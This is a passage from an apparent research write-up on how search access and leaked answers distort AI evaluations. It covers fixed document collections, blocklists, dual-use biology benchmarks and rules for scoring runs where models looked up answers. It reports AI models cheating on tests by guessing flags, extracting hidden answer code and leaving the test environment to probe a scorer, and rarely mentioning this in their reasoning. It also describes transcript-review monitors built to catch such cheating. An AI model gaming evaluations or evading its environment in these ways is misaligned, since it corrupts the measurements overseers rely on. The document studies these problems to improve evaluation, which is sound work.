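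With the documents fixed, Chen and colleagues could measure how much a score depends on the search engine. They compared BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that matches texts by meaning.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
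| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |

Changing the search engine more than doubled the scores of the two weaker models. An offline test with a poor search engine can therefore understate what a model would do on the real web, even if the collection contains every document the model needs. The amount of text shown from each document also matters. To save money, the tool returned only the opening of each document, a few hundred words out of an average of about 5,200. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the openings contained the answer.

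*CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, describes the trade-off between live search and a fixed collection like the one in *BrowseComp-Plus*. Live search is closer to ordinary browsing, but its results change from day to day, which makes a run hard to repeat. *CAFE* reports scores of 4.4%, 5.3%, 6.8% and 7.7% for a small model under four training regimes. On the live web, gaps that small could come from a change in the search index between runs. A fixed collection rules that out, although with 830 questions a one-point gap could still be chance.

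Newer collections are less tailored to the questions. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search methods for research agents, uses two of them. One is a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023, with about 6.1 million articles. It predates BrowseComp, which came out in 2025, so it works as a date cutoff that does not rely on page metadata. But the matching test has only 232 questions. The other collection has 553 million web documents, about 5,500 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus. Its makers built it independently of the test and did not arrange for it to contain the evidence, which is closer to the conditions a real agent faces.

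Building such a collection for a hazardous-knowledge test would be difficult. Chen and colleagues' students spent more than 400 hours on the work, or about 24 minutes for each question they checked, and questions about dangerous biology would need specialists instead of students. The developer would also have to guard the collection closely, because it would contain the most useful documents on each dangerous task, with the key passages marked.

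An offline collection also depends on the model staying inside the test environment, which the agents in the July 2026 incident did not do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to take answer keys.

### What happened to o3's ProtocolQA score

The ProtocolQA results show how much a filter can matter. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on the open-ended version, making it the only model in that system card to beat the median expert (42%). OpenAI warned that some contamination was possible because the model might find online discussion of the original test even if it could not retrieve the answers directly.

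Three months later, in the ChatGPT agent system card, OpenAI plotted a lower score for the same version of o3 and attributed the drop to further decontamination. The card's text gives no exact figure, but it reports that every model, including the top-scoring ChatGPT agent, scored below the median expert, so o3's revised score is under 42%.

The drop could be as small as one or two of the 108 questions, or much larger. OpenAI does not explain what the further decontamination involved. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues name protocols.io, a site where scientists share laboratory methods, among the sources they blocked for this test. If OpenAI blocked the same sources for o3, part of the lost score would be help that a real user could still get. The word "further" suggests that OpenAI was already filtering some sources in April, so even the 43% was probably not measured with unfiltered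 web access.

### Should testers block a protocol repository?

A site such as protocols.io holds both the test's source material and the pages a real user would consult, so either blocking it or leaving it open can distort the result.

The argument for blocking is that comparing a faulty protocol with the original will not help a user who has no correct version, or one whose written procedure is correct but whose experiment still fails. Blocking also makes it easier to compare the model with the experts if the experts worked without the originals, but OpenAI does not state whether they did.

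The argument for leaving the site open is that a test should reflect what a capable user could do. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI advises testers to use the strongest credible setup, including the tools that a capable user would reasonably use, and that user's model can open a protocol repository. Underestimating a model is also usually the more dangerous mistake in a safety test, because it can leave a hazardous model without the safeguards it needs.

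However, a higher score with the repository open does not by itself mean more uplift, because a person with an ordinary search engine can also open the repository. Blocking it for the model but not for the comparison group would make the measured uplift too low.

Testers can sometimes avoid the choice by using questions whose answers are not online. In its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a test built on unpublished experimental results, in which the model had a computer and an open browser. For each problem, the model had to work out which of five very similar proteins bind to a target. The designers chose candidates that all scored well in AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein structures, so that running standard software would not identify the binders. The model could look up methods and background, but not the experimental results.

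GPT-5.5 solved 0.4% of these problems in four attempts, well below the 50% that OpenAI had set as its level of concern, so leaving the browser open did not give the answers away. But the score may understate the model's knowledge. Exactly one protein in each set binds, so naming one at random would be right a fifth of the time, but the model was not told that only one binds. Like TroubleshootingBench, the test also cannot measure how much search helps with published work.

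For public tests built on public sources, the best option is to report two scores, one with the sources blocked and one with them available. Suppose two models both score 45% on ProtocolQA with its source repository available, but with it blocked the first scores 43% and the second 20%. Both scores are needed to tell that the models would be about equally helpful with a published procedure, but that only the first is likely to be much help with an unpublished one.

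A developer with two scores can also choose the more convenient one. Changing the filter alone moved o3's score from above the median expert's to below it. Developers should therefore decide before the test which score will count towards which conclusion, and publish the blocklist so that others can repeat the run. However, other people's models could also use the published list to find the answers when they search the web.

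## How should a score be corrected when a model looked up the answer?

No filter stops every lookup, so testers read the logs after a test to find successes that came from a published answer. They then have to decide how to score those successes. The same runs can produce very different scores depending on that decision.

### Finding lookups in the logs

A log, or transcript, records what the model searched for, which pages it opened, which commands it ran and what it answered. A large test produces thousands of logs, so testers usually have software pick out the suspicious ones for people to read.

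The simplest software searches for fixed strings of text. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it ignores context. Han and colleagues looked for copies of Humanity's Last Exam by flagging any Hugging Face address that contained "hle", a rule that would also flag an address containing "athlete". They also recommend searching the retrieved pages for the exact wording of test questions, which would catch copies on any site but miss paraphrases.

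Language models can judge cases that have no fixed wording. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes examples of both pattern matching and judgment by a language model. A pattern-matching program finds commands that failed because software was missing, since the error message hardly varies. A language model judges whether an agent refused its task, because a refusal can take any form. For lookups, pattern matching can find the flag in a hacking exercise, which is a fixed string, but finding a page that explains the decisive step can require a language model because the page could use any words.

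CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to review transcripts for cheating. Each model receives the transcript, the official score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that test, with examples of what to count and what to ignore. For each suspected case of cheating, the model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason, and the numbers of the relevant messages. Several models review the same transcript, and CAISI reports the cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

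The reviewers also mark whether the cheating produced the correct answer, because many attempts at cheating fail. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, CAISI found that every model tried to guess a flag at least once and none guessed correctly. These failed attempts may be worrying for other reasons, but they don't affect the score.

CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search. People then checked the flagged cases and tightened the criteria. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, false alarms became less common once the reviewers could see the intended solutions. Disagreements between reviewers also helped CAISI find unclear rules.

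People usually check only what the software has flagged, so the resulting counts are lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gives the same warning about its own analysis of hacking tests. The institute also found that models rarely mention cheating in their reasoning, so reviewers need to check the searches and commands too.

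### Hints and partial solutions

Some flagged runs are hard even for a person to classify, partly because what a model searched for can differ from what it found. If a model searches for a general technique and happens to find the answer, its score needs correcting even though it wasn't trying to cheat. No correction is needed when a model searches for the answer but finds only solutions to other exercises.

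It is also hard to tell how much a hint helped, and a label of "contaminated" or "clean" doesn't show this. Suppose an exercise has four steps, and the model finds a page that explains the second. If it works out the other three alone, it has shown some of the ability that the exercise measures, but perhaps not enough to solve it unaided. If it had already completed the second step before opening the page, the hint made no difference.

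Wang and colleagues label each step of a run separately, so a single run can contain all three of their grades of leakage. This keeps more detail, but testers still need one verdict per run to calculate a score, and they must decide which grade is serious enough to count.

Even a legitimate tool can contain an answer. CAISI accepts the use of FactorDB, a public database of factored numbers, in cryptography exercises. Some of these exercises depend on factoring one large number. If an earlier contestant has added its factors to the database, a model can look them up and skip the hardest part.

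Clear rules in the model's instructions make some of these cases easier to judge. For a test on known software flaws, CAISI used to not let models look up any further information about the flaw. It now lets them read the software's source code, as human researchers would, but forbids them to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. Reviewers can then check each page the model opened against the written rule.

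### OpenAI's analysis of hacking exercises

OpenAI tested deep research, with and without browsing, on more than 100 public capture-the-flag exercises at high-school, collegiate and professional level. It first checked that every exercise could still be solved offline, then recorded 16 runs per exercise.

In the table, pass@12 is the share of exercises that the model solved at least once in 12 attempts, and pass@1 is the average success rate per attempt. All figures are for the released version of the model.

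| Level | Pass@12 without browsing | Pass@12 with browsing | Pass@1 with browsing | Pass@1 with browsing, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

Browsing seemed to help a great deal. On collegiate exercises, a single attempt with browsing succeeded slightly more often than the best of 12 attempts without it.

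When OpenAI examined the logs, however, it found many runs in which the model had read the flag or a crucial step in a published solution to the same exercise. It removed those runs and recalculated the scores. The new scores were within the margin of error of the pass@1 scores without browsing, and OpenAI concluded that the gain came mainly from contamination.

OpenAI used pass@1 for this comparison because some exercises no longer had 12 valid runs. Each exercise started with 16, so at least five runs of each affected exercise must have been contaminated.

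Pass@12 can greatly exaggerate the effect of lookups, because one lucky search in 12 attempts is enough. Suppose a model can't solve an exercise unaided but finds the flag online in 10% of its runs. Its pass@1 on that exercise is 10%, but its chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts is much higher:

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

The corrected pass@1 scores therefore don't show how far the 91% for collegiate exercises would fall.

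The result also doesn't rule out a modest benefit from legitimate browsing. OpenAI calculated its margins of error by resampling the attempts at each exercise while keeping the set of exercises fixed, which it warns can make the margins too narrow when a test has few problems. Wider margins would make it even harder to tell a small benefit from none.

The clearest published case of correcting for lookups still comes from hacking rather than biology. OpenAI compared the same model on the same exercises with browsing, without it, and with the lookups removed. The exercises use flags, which also make many lookups easy to recognise. Removing the runs contaminated by lookups cut the collegiate score by nearly a third and the professional score by 40%.

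For the public biology tests in the same system card, OpenAI inferred that contamination had little effect because scores with and without browsing were similar. Similar scores are weaker evidence, because gains from looking up answers and losses from misleading search results can cancel out.

Removing lookups is also easier to justify for hacking exercises than for published laboratory procedures, which a real user could look up too.

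### Four ways to score the same runs

Testers who find a lookup can apply one of four rules:

- Keep the run and count it as a success.
- Drop the run, removing it from both the successes and the total.
- Mark the run wrong.
- Repeat the run with the source blocked, and count the new result.

Suppose a test has two tasks, and a model attempts each ten times. Task A has no solution online, and the model succeeds six times. On Task B, the model succeeds in eight runs by looking up the answer and fails in the other two. When the testers block the source and repeat those eight runs, the model succeeds in two.

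| Rule | Task A | Task B | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 14 of 20, or 70% |
| Drop | 6 of 10 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 12, or 50% |
| Mark wrong | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Repeat | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 20, or 40% |

Repeating the runs usually gives the best estimate of what the model can do without the published answer, because it is the only rule that tests this directly. Keeping the runs assumes that all eight would have succeeded anyway, while marking them wrong assumes that none would have. A developer who lacks the resources to repeat the runs can report the two resulting scores as upper and lower limits, as long as the log review has found every lookup.

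CAISI suggests discarding the affected runs when violations are rare and automatically marking them as failures when violations are common. This is reasonable for ranking models, where the main worry is undeserved credit. But in a test for dangerous abilities, marking runs as failures is the less cautious choice, because it can hide an ability the model has, and this risk grows with the number of lookups.

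When a score is well below the level of concern, it is safer to include runs in which the model looked up the answer. OpenAI reports that deep research did not reach its high-risk threshold for cybersecurity even with such runs included, so correcting for lookups could not have changed that result.

METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the choice of correction can matter. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated mostly by exploiting flaws in the test, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted these runs as failures, as it normally does, 71 hours when it dropped them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures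 a robust measurement.

### Why dropping runs can bias a score

Dropping contaminated runs may bias the score, even though the model gets neither credit nor blame for them. Lookups depend on which tasks have answers online and on when the model goes looking, so the runs that remain may be easier or harder than the original set.

In the worked example, ten of the 12 runs left after dropping eight are from Task A. The model is better at Task A, so the pooled score of 50% is higher than the 40% from repeating the runs. Averaging the two tasks' scores gives the tasks equal weight, but the only runs left for Task B are two failures, so the average is 30%, which is too low.

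A pooled score can also be too low if the answers online are mostly for easy tasks, as may happen when the easy tasks are popular beginners' exercises. Suppose the model succeeds in two of ten runs on Task A. On Task B, it looks up the answer in eight of ten runs and solves the other two unaided. When the testers repeat those eight runs, it solves seven. Dropping the lookups gives 4 of 12, or 33%, whereas repeating them gives 11 of 20, or 55%.

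Something similar may explain why Han and colleagues could detect the benefit Sonar Deep Research got from copies of GPQA only by rerunning the questions with Hugging Face blocked. The agent may have found copies mostly for questions it would otherwise have struggled with, so the copies only raised its accuracy on those questions to the average.

In METR's evaluation, dropping runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the time horizon then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

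OpenAI also dropped runs in its analysis of hacking exercises, but it doesn't explain how it averaged the ones that remained. If it pooled them, its published scores imply a minimum for the share of runs that it removed:

minimum share removed = (score before − score after) ÷ (100% − score after)

This means OpenAI removed at least 9% of the high-school runs, 29% of the collegiate runs and 14% of the professional runs. The formula assumes that every removed run was a success. If some were failures, OpenAI must have removed more runs to produce the same fall in score. The collegiate score was 56.8% with the removed runs included and 39% with them dropped. Marking them wrong would have made it 28% at most.

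Repeating runs can introduce a bias of its own if the model looks for a published answer only after failing to solve the problem. Suppose it has a 30% chance of solving a task unaided and looks up the answer whenever it fails. Testers who repeat only the lookup runs give the model a second chance in the 70% of cases where it failed the first time. The corrected score is then too high:

30% + (70% × 30%) = 51%

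Testers can avoid this by blocking the source and repeating every run of an affected task, including those in which the model didn't look up the answer. This requires more runs, and testers still have to read the new logs to check whether the model found another copy of the answer.

### Anthropic's corrections to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used two rules when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp. In the single-agent run, it marked the three problems with leaked answers wrong without rerunning them, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the multi-agent run, it reran the 11 problems with leaked answers after blocking the pages that leaked them, and the model still answered eight correctly.

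Both scores fell by 0.24 points because each correction removed three correct answers from a test of 1,266 questions. The table shows the scores each rule would have given. Only the two marked as published are Anthropic's corrected scores, and those for the "keep" rule are its original scores.

| Rule | Single agent | Multi-agent | Multi-agent lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 83.97% | 86.81% | 2.8 |
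| Drop | 83.93% | 86.69% | 2.8 |
| Mark wrong | 83.73% (published) | 85.94% | 2.2 |
| Repeat | 83.73% to 83.97% | 86.57% (published) | 2.6 to 2.8 |

The multi-agent system's published score is 2.8 points higher than the single agent's, but only the multi-agent system got a second attempt at its leaked problems. If Anthropic had marked every leaked answer wrong in both runs, the lead would have been 2.2 points.

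Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so its results for other settings, such as lower limits on how much text the model could process, may still include leaked answers. The effect is probably small, since the choice of rule would have changed each corrected score by less than a point.

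## What does a comparison of browsing and closed-book runs show?

Reading transcripts takes time, so testers often run a test with and without search instead. If the two scores are close, they conclude that looking up answers made little difference. OpenAI used this check when it ran deep research on public biology tests. But close scores don't prove that search had little effect, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

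### Three parts of one difference

Search can raise a score in two ways and lower it in one:

browsing score − closed-book score = gain from legitimate retrieval + gain from leaked answers − loss from distraction or wasted effort

In principle, testers can count both types of gain and the loss. A question counts as a gain if the model gets it right only with search, and as a loss if the model gets it right only without search. Questions with the same result in both runs don't affect the difference in scores. Testers can then use the transcripts to identify which gains came from leaked answers.

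The table shows three hypothetical models, each of which scores 50% on a closed-book test of 100 questions.

| | Gain from legitimate retrieval | Gain from leaked answers | Loss | Browsing score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| Model B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 50% | 0 |
| Model C | 2 | 10 | 12 | 50% | 0 |

Only Model A is nearly unaffected by search. Search gives Model B real help with 12 questions, and the model could score 62% if its developer fixed whatever causes the losses. Model C finds leaked answers to a tenth of the questions and would score 40% without them. A tester who looked only at the difference between browsing and closed-book scores would treat all three models alike.

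Large gains and losses have occurred together in practice. For example, when Provatas and colleagues tested a biomedical agent on WMDP, new mistakes offset about two-thirds of its gains.

With browsing, a model can miss a question it would have answered correctly closed-book. It may replace its own correct answer with one from a misleading page, or run out of steps before settling on an answer. Some apparent misses are marking errors. OpenAI's safety report *ChatGPT agent* gives SimpleQA scores of 91.4% for the agent and 95.4% for o3 with browsing. When OpenAI looked into the gap, it found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had turned up possible flaws in the marking rubric. Both models could search, but the same problem could lower a browsing score relative to a closed-book one.

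The closed-book score limits how large each part can be. A model can lose only questions it would have got right without search, and gain only those it would have got wrong. With a closed-book score of 27%, the loss can be as high as 27 points. At 87%, the two gains together can't exceed 13 points.

Counting gains and losses separately also requires more than one attempt per question, because a model's answers vary between runs even under the same conditions. These chance changes roughly cancel in the overall difference, but they make both the gains and the losses look larger. Testers can repeat the closed-book run to see how many answers change by chance.

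### Deep research's biology scores

The table gives the results for deep research. OpenAI states the scores behind the dashes only in charts.

| Test | Contamination, according to OpenAI | Without browsing | With browsing | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Some risk from online discussion | 27% | 28% | +1 |
| BioLP-Bench | Contaminated, because published | – | – | +2 |
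| WMDP biology | Contaminated, because published | 87% | 90% | +3 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | None | 68% (probably) | 72% (probably) | +4 (probably) |
| Virology troubleshooting | None | – | 55% | Positive |

BioLP-Bench has 800 questions about 11 laboratory protocols. On the virology test, the helpful-only version scored 62% with browsing, 7 points more than the released version.

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether browsing raised or lowered the model's tacit-knowledge score. It lists the results "with and without browsing" as 68% and 72%. If the scores are in that order, browsing lowered the score by 4 points on a test that has no leaked answers. A few sentences later, though, OpenAI reports a 4% uplift from browsing. This explicit statement is probably the better guide, since OpenAI added "respectively" to a similar list for ProtocolQA but not to this one.

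OpenAI takes the small differences between browsing and closed-book runs on BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA as a sign that the model was not finding hints or solutions online. But it attributes the higher browsing score on the virology test, whose questions are unpublished, to useful information the model found on the web.

Comparing the public and private tests gives this interpretation some support. Leaked answers should add nothing to scores on the private tacit-knowledge test, so its 4-point difference is legitimate gains minus losses. If leaks were the main cause of the differences on the public tests, those differences should be larger, but they are smaller. However, the tests also vary in subject and difficulty, so search might be less useful on the public ones.

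The ProtocolQA result is also surprising because a model that found the original protocols could in theory gain more than 30 points, but deep research gained only one. Either it seldom found and used the originals, or losses on other questions cancelled most of its gains. OpenAI doesn't report how many individual answers changed, a figure that would help distinguish these explanations.

On BioLP-Bench, browsing seems to have affected the two versions of the model differently. It raised the released version's score by 2 points, but the helpful-only version did no better with browsing than without. The two highest scores came from the released version with browsing and the helpful-only version without it. The system card reports a similarly mixed result outside biology, on a test based on OpenAI's job interviews. With browsing, deep research scored 2 points higher on the multiple-choice questions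 but lower on the coding problems, of which there were only 18.

### How much could be chance

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so one percentage point is about one question. If the model attempted each question once, it got 30 right with browsing and 29 without.

Suppose that the two runs were independent samples of questions, each with a success rate of about 27.5%. The 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be:

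1.96 × √(2 × 0.275 × 0.725 ÷ 108) ≈ 12 points

The true effect of browsing could then be anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 13. The test would need about 15,000 questions to reduce the margin of error to one point.

This margin is too wide, because both runs used the same questions. If the test happens to include many hard ones, both scores fall, and the effect largely disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. With the questions paired in this way, the margin depends mainly on how many results changed between the runs:

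95% margin = 1.96 × √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² ÷ n) ÷ n

In the table below, n is the number of questions, "gained" is the number the model got right only with browsing, and "lost" is the number it got right only without browsing. All three rows are consistent with 30 and 29 correct answers.

| Gained | Lost | Difference in points | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
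| 15 | 14 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| 22 | 21 | 0.9 | 11.9 |

The last row is what two unrelated runs would produce, so pairing doesn't reduce the margin there. The top row's margin is less than half as large, but it still allows for a true gain of more than 5 points. OpenAI could have narrowed the range without further testing by publishing the gained and lost counts.

OpenAI's own margins of error treat the questions as fixed, which is appropriate for asking whether leaks inflated the score on these 108 questions. They are too narrow for asking whether browsing helps with laboratory protocols in general, because the result also depends on which protocols the test covers. The margins come from resampling the model's attempts, which is unreliable when there are few attempts. If a model fails a question every time, resampling shows no variation, even though the next attempt might succeed.

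The other public tests are larger. OpenAI used 1,520 WMDP biology questions, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 points even without pairing, so the 3-point rise is probably not due to chance. For BioLP-Bench, the same calculation gives a margin of about 5 points, more than twice the measured difference. The real margin could be wider because the benchmark's 800 questions come from only 11 protocols, and a model that finds one of them online may gain on dozens of questions.

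### A small rise near the top of the scale

A difference in points also hides how much room a score had to rise. On WMDP, the model got 13% of the questions wrong without browsing and 10% wrong with it:

(13 − 10) ÷ 13 ≈ 23%

On WMDP, browsing therefore removed nearly a quarter of the errors made without it, about 46 of 198. It removed an eighth of the errors on the tacit-knowledge test, assuming the likelier order of the scores, and about one in 70 on ProtocolQA. By this measure, WMDP shows the largest of the three gains, although OpenAI wrote of that test that "we don't observe major uplift from browsing access".

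Leaked answers could account for the whole WMDP gain if the model found the answers to just 3% of the questions, all of which it would otherwise have got wrong. This is plausible, since Han and colleagues measured a rate of about 3.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. If the model had instead looked up easy and hard questions at the same rate, it would have needed to find the answers to about 23% of the test, which is much less likely. The transcripts could settle whether leaked answers explain the gain, which can't be determined from the two scores alone.

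The difference between the two runs also shrinks as a model's closed-book score nears the test's maximum, however useful search is, because search has fewer errors left to correct. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, human experts score 60% on WMDP, while o1 scored about 87%. Epoch AI considers two of the three main public biology tests largely saturated, with the Virology Capabilities Test as the exception.

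Knowledge also affects a narrower range of WMDP scores than the full scale suggests, because a model can beat random guessing without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, whereas random guessing would score 25%.

Changing a test's format can restore some of the room for scores to rise. According to AI Frontiers, o3 scored 78% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, which leaves at most 22 points to gain. Deep research, which OpenAI built from an early version of o3, scored below 30% on the open-ended version.

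Models also still have room to improve on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio reports that a later, pre-release OpenAI model scored 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points, over at least ten runs. The model beat every human expert who had taken the test but got nearly half of the questions wrong. The 0.3-point margin must reflect variation between runs, because a margin that small from sampling questions would require tens of thousands of them.

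### When the two runs differ in more than search

A comparison isolates the effect of search only if everything else stays the same, and often it doesn't.

Refusals are the simplest example. The released version of deep research refused the long-form biorisk questions and scored 0% on the steps that involve physical work. If a model refuses every question in both runs, the difference is zero, however much search could have helped. Partial refusals can also distort the result. Suppose browsing would raise a model's score by 5 points, but alarming material on the pages it opens makes it refuse another 5% of the questions, all of which it would have answered correctly. The difference is again zero. A helpful-only version avoids this problem, but the differences OpenAI reports for ProtocolQA, BioLP-Bench and WMDP all come from the released version. Refusals probably mattered little on WMDP, where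 both versions scored 90% with browsing. SecureBio reports refusals separately from the score and found none in its test of the pre-release model, which makes its result easier to interpret.

Developers may also tune the browsing and closed-book runs unequally. For its hacking and software tests, OpenAI adjusted the helpful-only model's settings and tools to improve its results without browsing, but didn't do the same for the browsing runs. This is sensible if the aim is to find the model's highest closed-book score, but it makes browsing look less useful than it is. OpenAI doesn't mention a similar adjustment for the biology tests.

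Training can bias the comparison in the other direction. OpenAI trained deep research to work with a browser, and a commenter in the discussion thread *OpenAI releases deep research agent* pointed out that it might do worse than the original o3 without its tools. That would lower the closed-book score and make search look more valuable than it is. A tester could check for this by adding a third run with a closely related model that was not trained to browse.

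The comparison also depends on how much text the model may process, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A browsing run usually takes longer, so the model may also reason for longer. Suppose a model scores 60% in a short closed-book run, 66% in a closed-book run with ten times as many tokens, and 68% in a browsing run of that longer length. Comparing the browsing run with the short one would credit search with 8 percentage points, although 6 of them come from longer reasoning. Equal token limits don't fully solve this, because a model without search may stop early and leave most of its allowance unused. Developers should therefore report how many tokens the model used in each condition, as well as the limits.

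Readers can rarely check for these problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks developers' reports against STREAM, a list of 23 criteria for describing chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, but 8 of 22 for the long-form biorisk questions. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any one test, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

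### Models that never learned the material

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling both what a model knows and what it can read, as the *Deep Ignorance* team did. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full collection, while the others learned from versions without documents related to dangerous biology. The team kept the rest of the training the same, so any difference between the models should come from the missing documents.

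The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. A milder filter had a second language model review the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.

The team also tried circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it deals with a chosen subject. The table's closed-book scores come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page about the models by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work. For WMDP, the team used only questions whose answers are hard to guess from the options. In a separate version, the model judged each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores about 25%.

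| Model | WMDP biology, options together | WMDP biology, options judged separately | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Strictest filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% |

Filtering removed much of the measured knowledge with little loss of general ability. The team then tested the models when they could read the missing material. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the summaries of 1,000 biology papers to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions that experts should be able to answer from memory. Non-experts were meant to find them hard without the paper's summary and trivial with it. Each model took the test twice, once with the relevant summary and once without.

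The filtered model scored close to chance without the summaries and almost as well as the unfiltered model with them. The team suggests that the best results may require both learned knowledge and supplied text. Filtered models with circuit breaking still had trouble answering correctly even when the supplied text contained the answer.

A closed-book score is a poor guide to what a model could do with search. Averaged across the two WMDP formats, the strictly filtered models score 26% with circuit breaking and 30% without it. Both scores are near chance, but only one of the models can make good use of a relevant document.

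The experiment also shows why the gain from search is a poor measure of danger. The filtered model gains more from the summaries than the unfiltered one because it starts with less knowledge, but its score with them is still slightly lower. A developer who ranked the models by gain would consider the filtered one more dangerous, even though it would help its user slightly less.

The results may not fully carry over to real searching. In its account of *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI compares supplying the summary to search with perfect retrieval, since the model sees no noisy, misleading or conflicting text. The experiment therefore measures what a model can gain from reading with almost no distraction, and doesn't test whether it could have found the right paper. The models are also small and not trained to follow instructions, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current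 product.

The gain from reading the summary also does not amount to uplift for a user. *Deep Ignorance* notes that if a search tool can supply the harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, and the model would probably add little. This argument is most convincing when a single page states the answer.

### Agents that search for what they already know

The *Deep Ignorance* team supplied the right document, while *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) removed the right documents. Removing them comes closest to directly measuring the loss term.

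Six models took four tests closed-book, although the tests are supposed to require searching or other tools. Depending on the model and test, they solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions at least once in four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 reached 44.5% on BrowseComp without any search.

Next they used BrowseComp-Plus, the fixed document collection that Chen and colleagues built, and deleted every document that supported a correct answer. The search tool still worked but could return only irrelevant pages and convincing distractors. Both types of gain should therefore have been close to zero, leaving little except the loss.

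| Model | Points lost | Closed-book | Searching, with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 36.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.2 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.9 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.5 | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 13.9 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| GLM 5.0 | 13.9 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Average | 19.9 | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with a useless search tool than with no search tool. The researchers conclude that failed searches lead models to abandon correct answers.

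An ordinary browsing run would probably lose less than 20 points, since the supporting pages are usually available on the real web. The scoring may also have added to the 20-point loss, because a closed-book model that makes four different guesses gets credit if any of them is right, while a model that searches and finds no support may be less willing to guess. Still, even a quarter of this loss would be larger than any difference OpenAI reported for deep research's biology tests.

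Much of the searching in the transcripts was an attempt to confirm a guess, which helps explain the losses. For each search, the researchers traced whether its key information had first appeared in a retrieved page or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of all searches came from the model's reasoning, and the share rose above 60% later in a run. When a search returned a page that supported the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

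To measure searching without this help from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, and the writers avoided widely reported events. Checkers discarded a question if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes, or if older pages contained enough information to answer it.

All models scored below 2% on the new questions without search. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The abstract puts the drop at 25 to 40 points, but in the full results it ranges from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0. DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but beat five other models on the new test.

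The new questions don't seem to be harder for people than BrowseComp's. Human searchers, who had to try for at least two hours before giving up, solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. This supports the view that the models had been relying on memory. The researchers attribute the closed-book scores to broad knowledge, but BrowseComp has been public since 2025, so some models may instead have seen its questions in training.

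Neither test includes questions about dangerous biology, but the same habit could explain small differences between browsing and closed-book scores on tests that do. WMDP tests established knowledge, much of which a strong model has already learned, so its searches may mostly confirm answers it would have given anyway. Search may help much more with material published after the model's training. On LiveBrowseComp, models score almost nothing without search, so nearly all of their score comes from searching. A developer who finds a 3-point difference on WMDP therefore can't assume that search would add only 3 points on a test based on last month's papers.

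The run with the evidence removed also suggests a way to estimate all three parts of the difference. It requires four runs of the same test with the same token limits. Suppose a model gets these scores:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | 40% |
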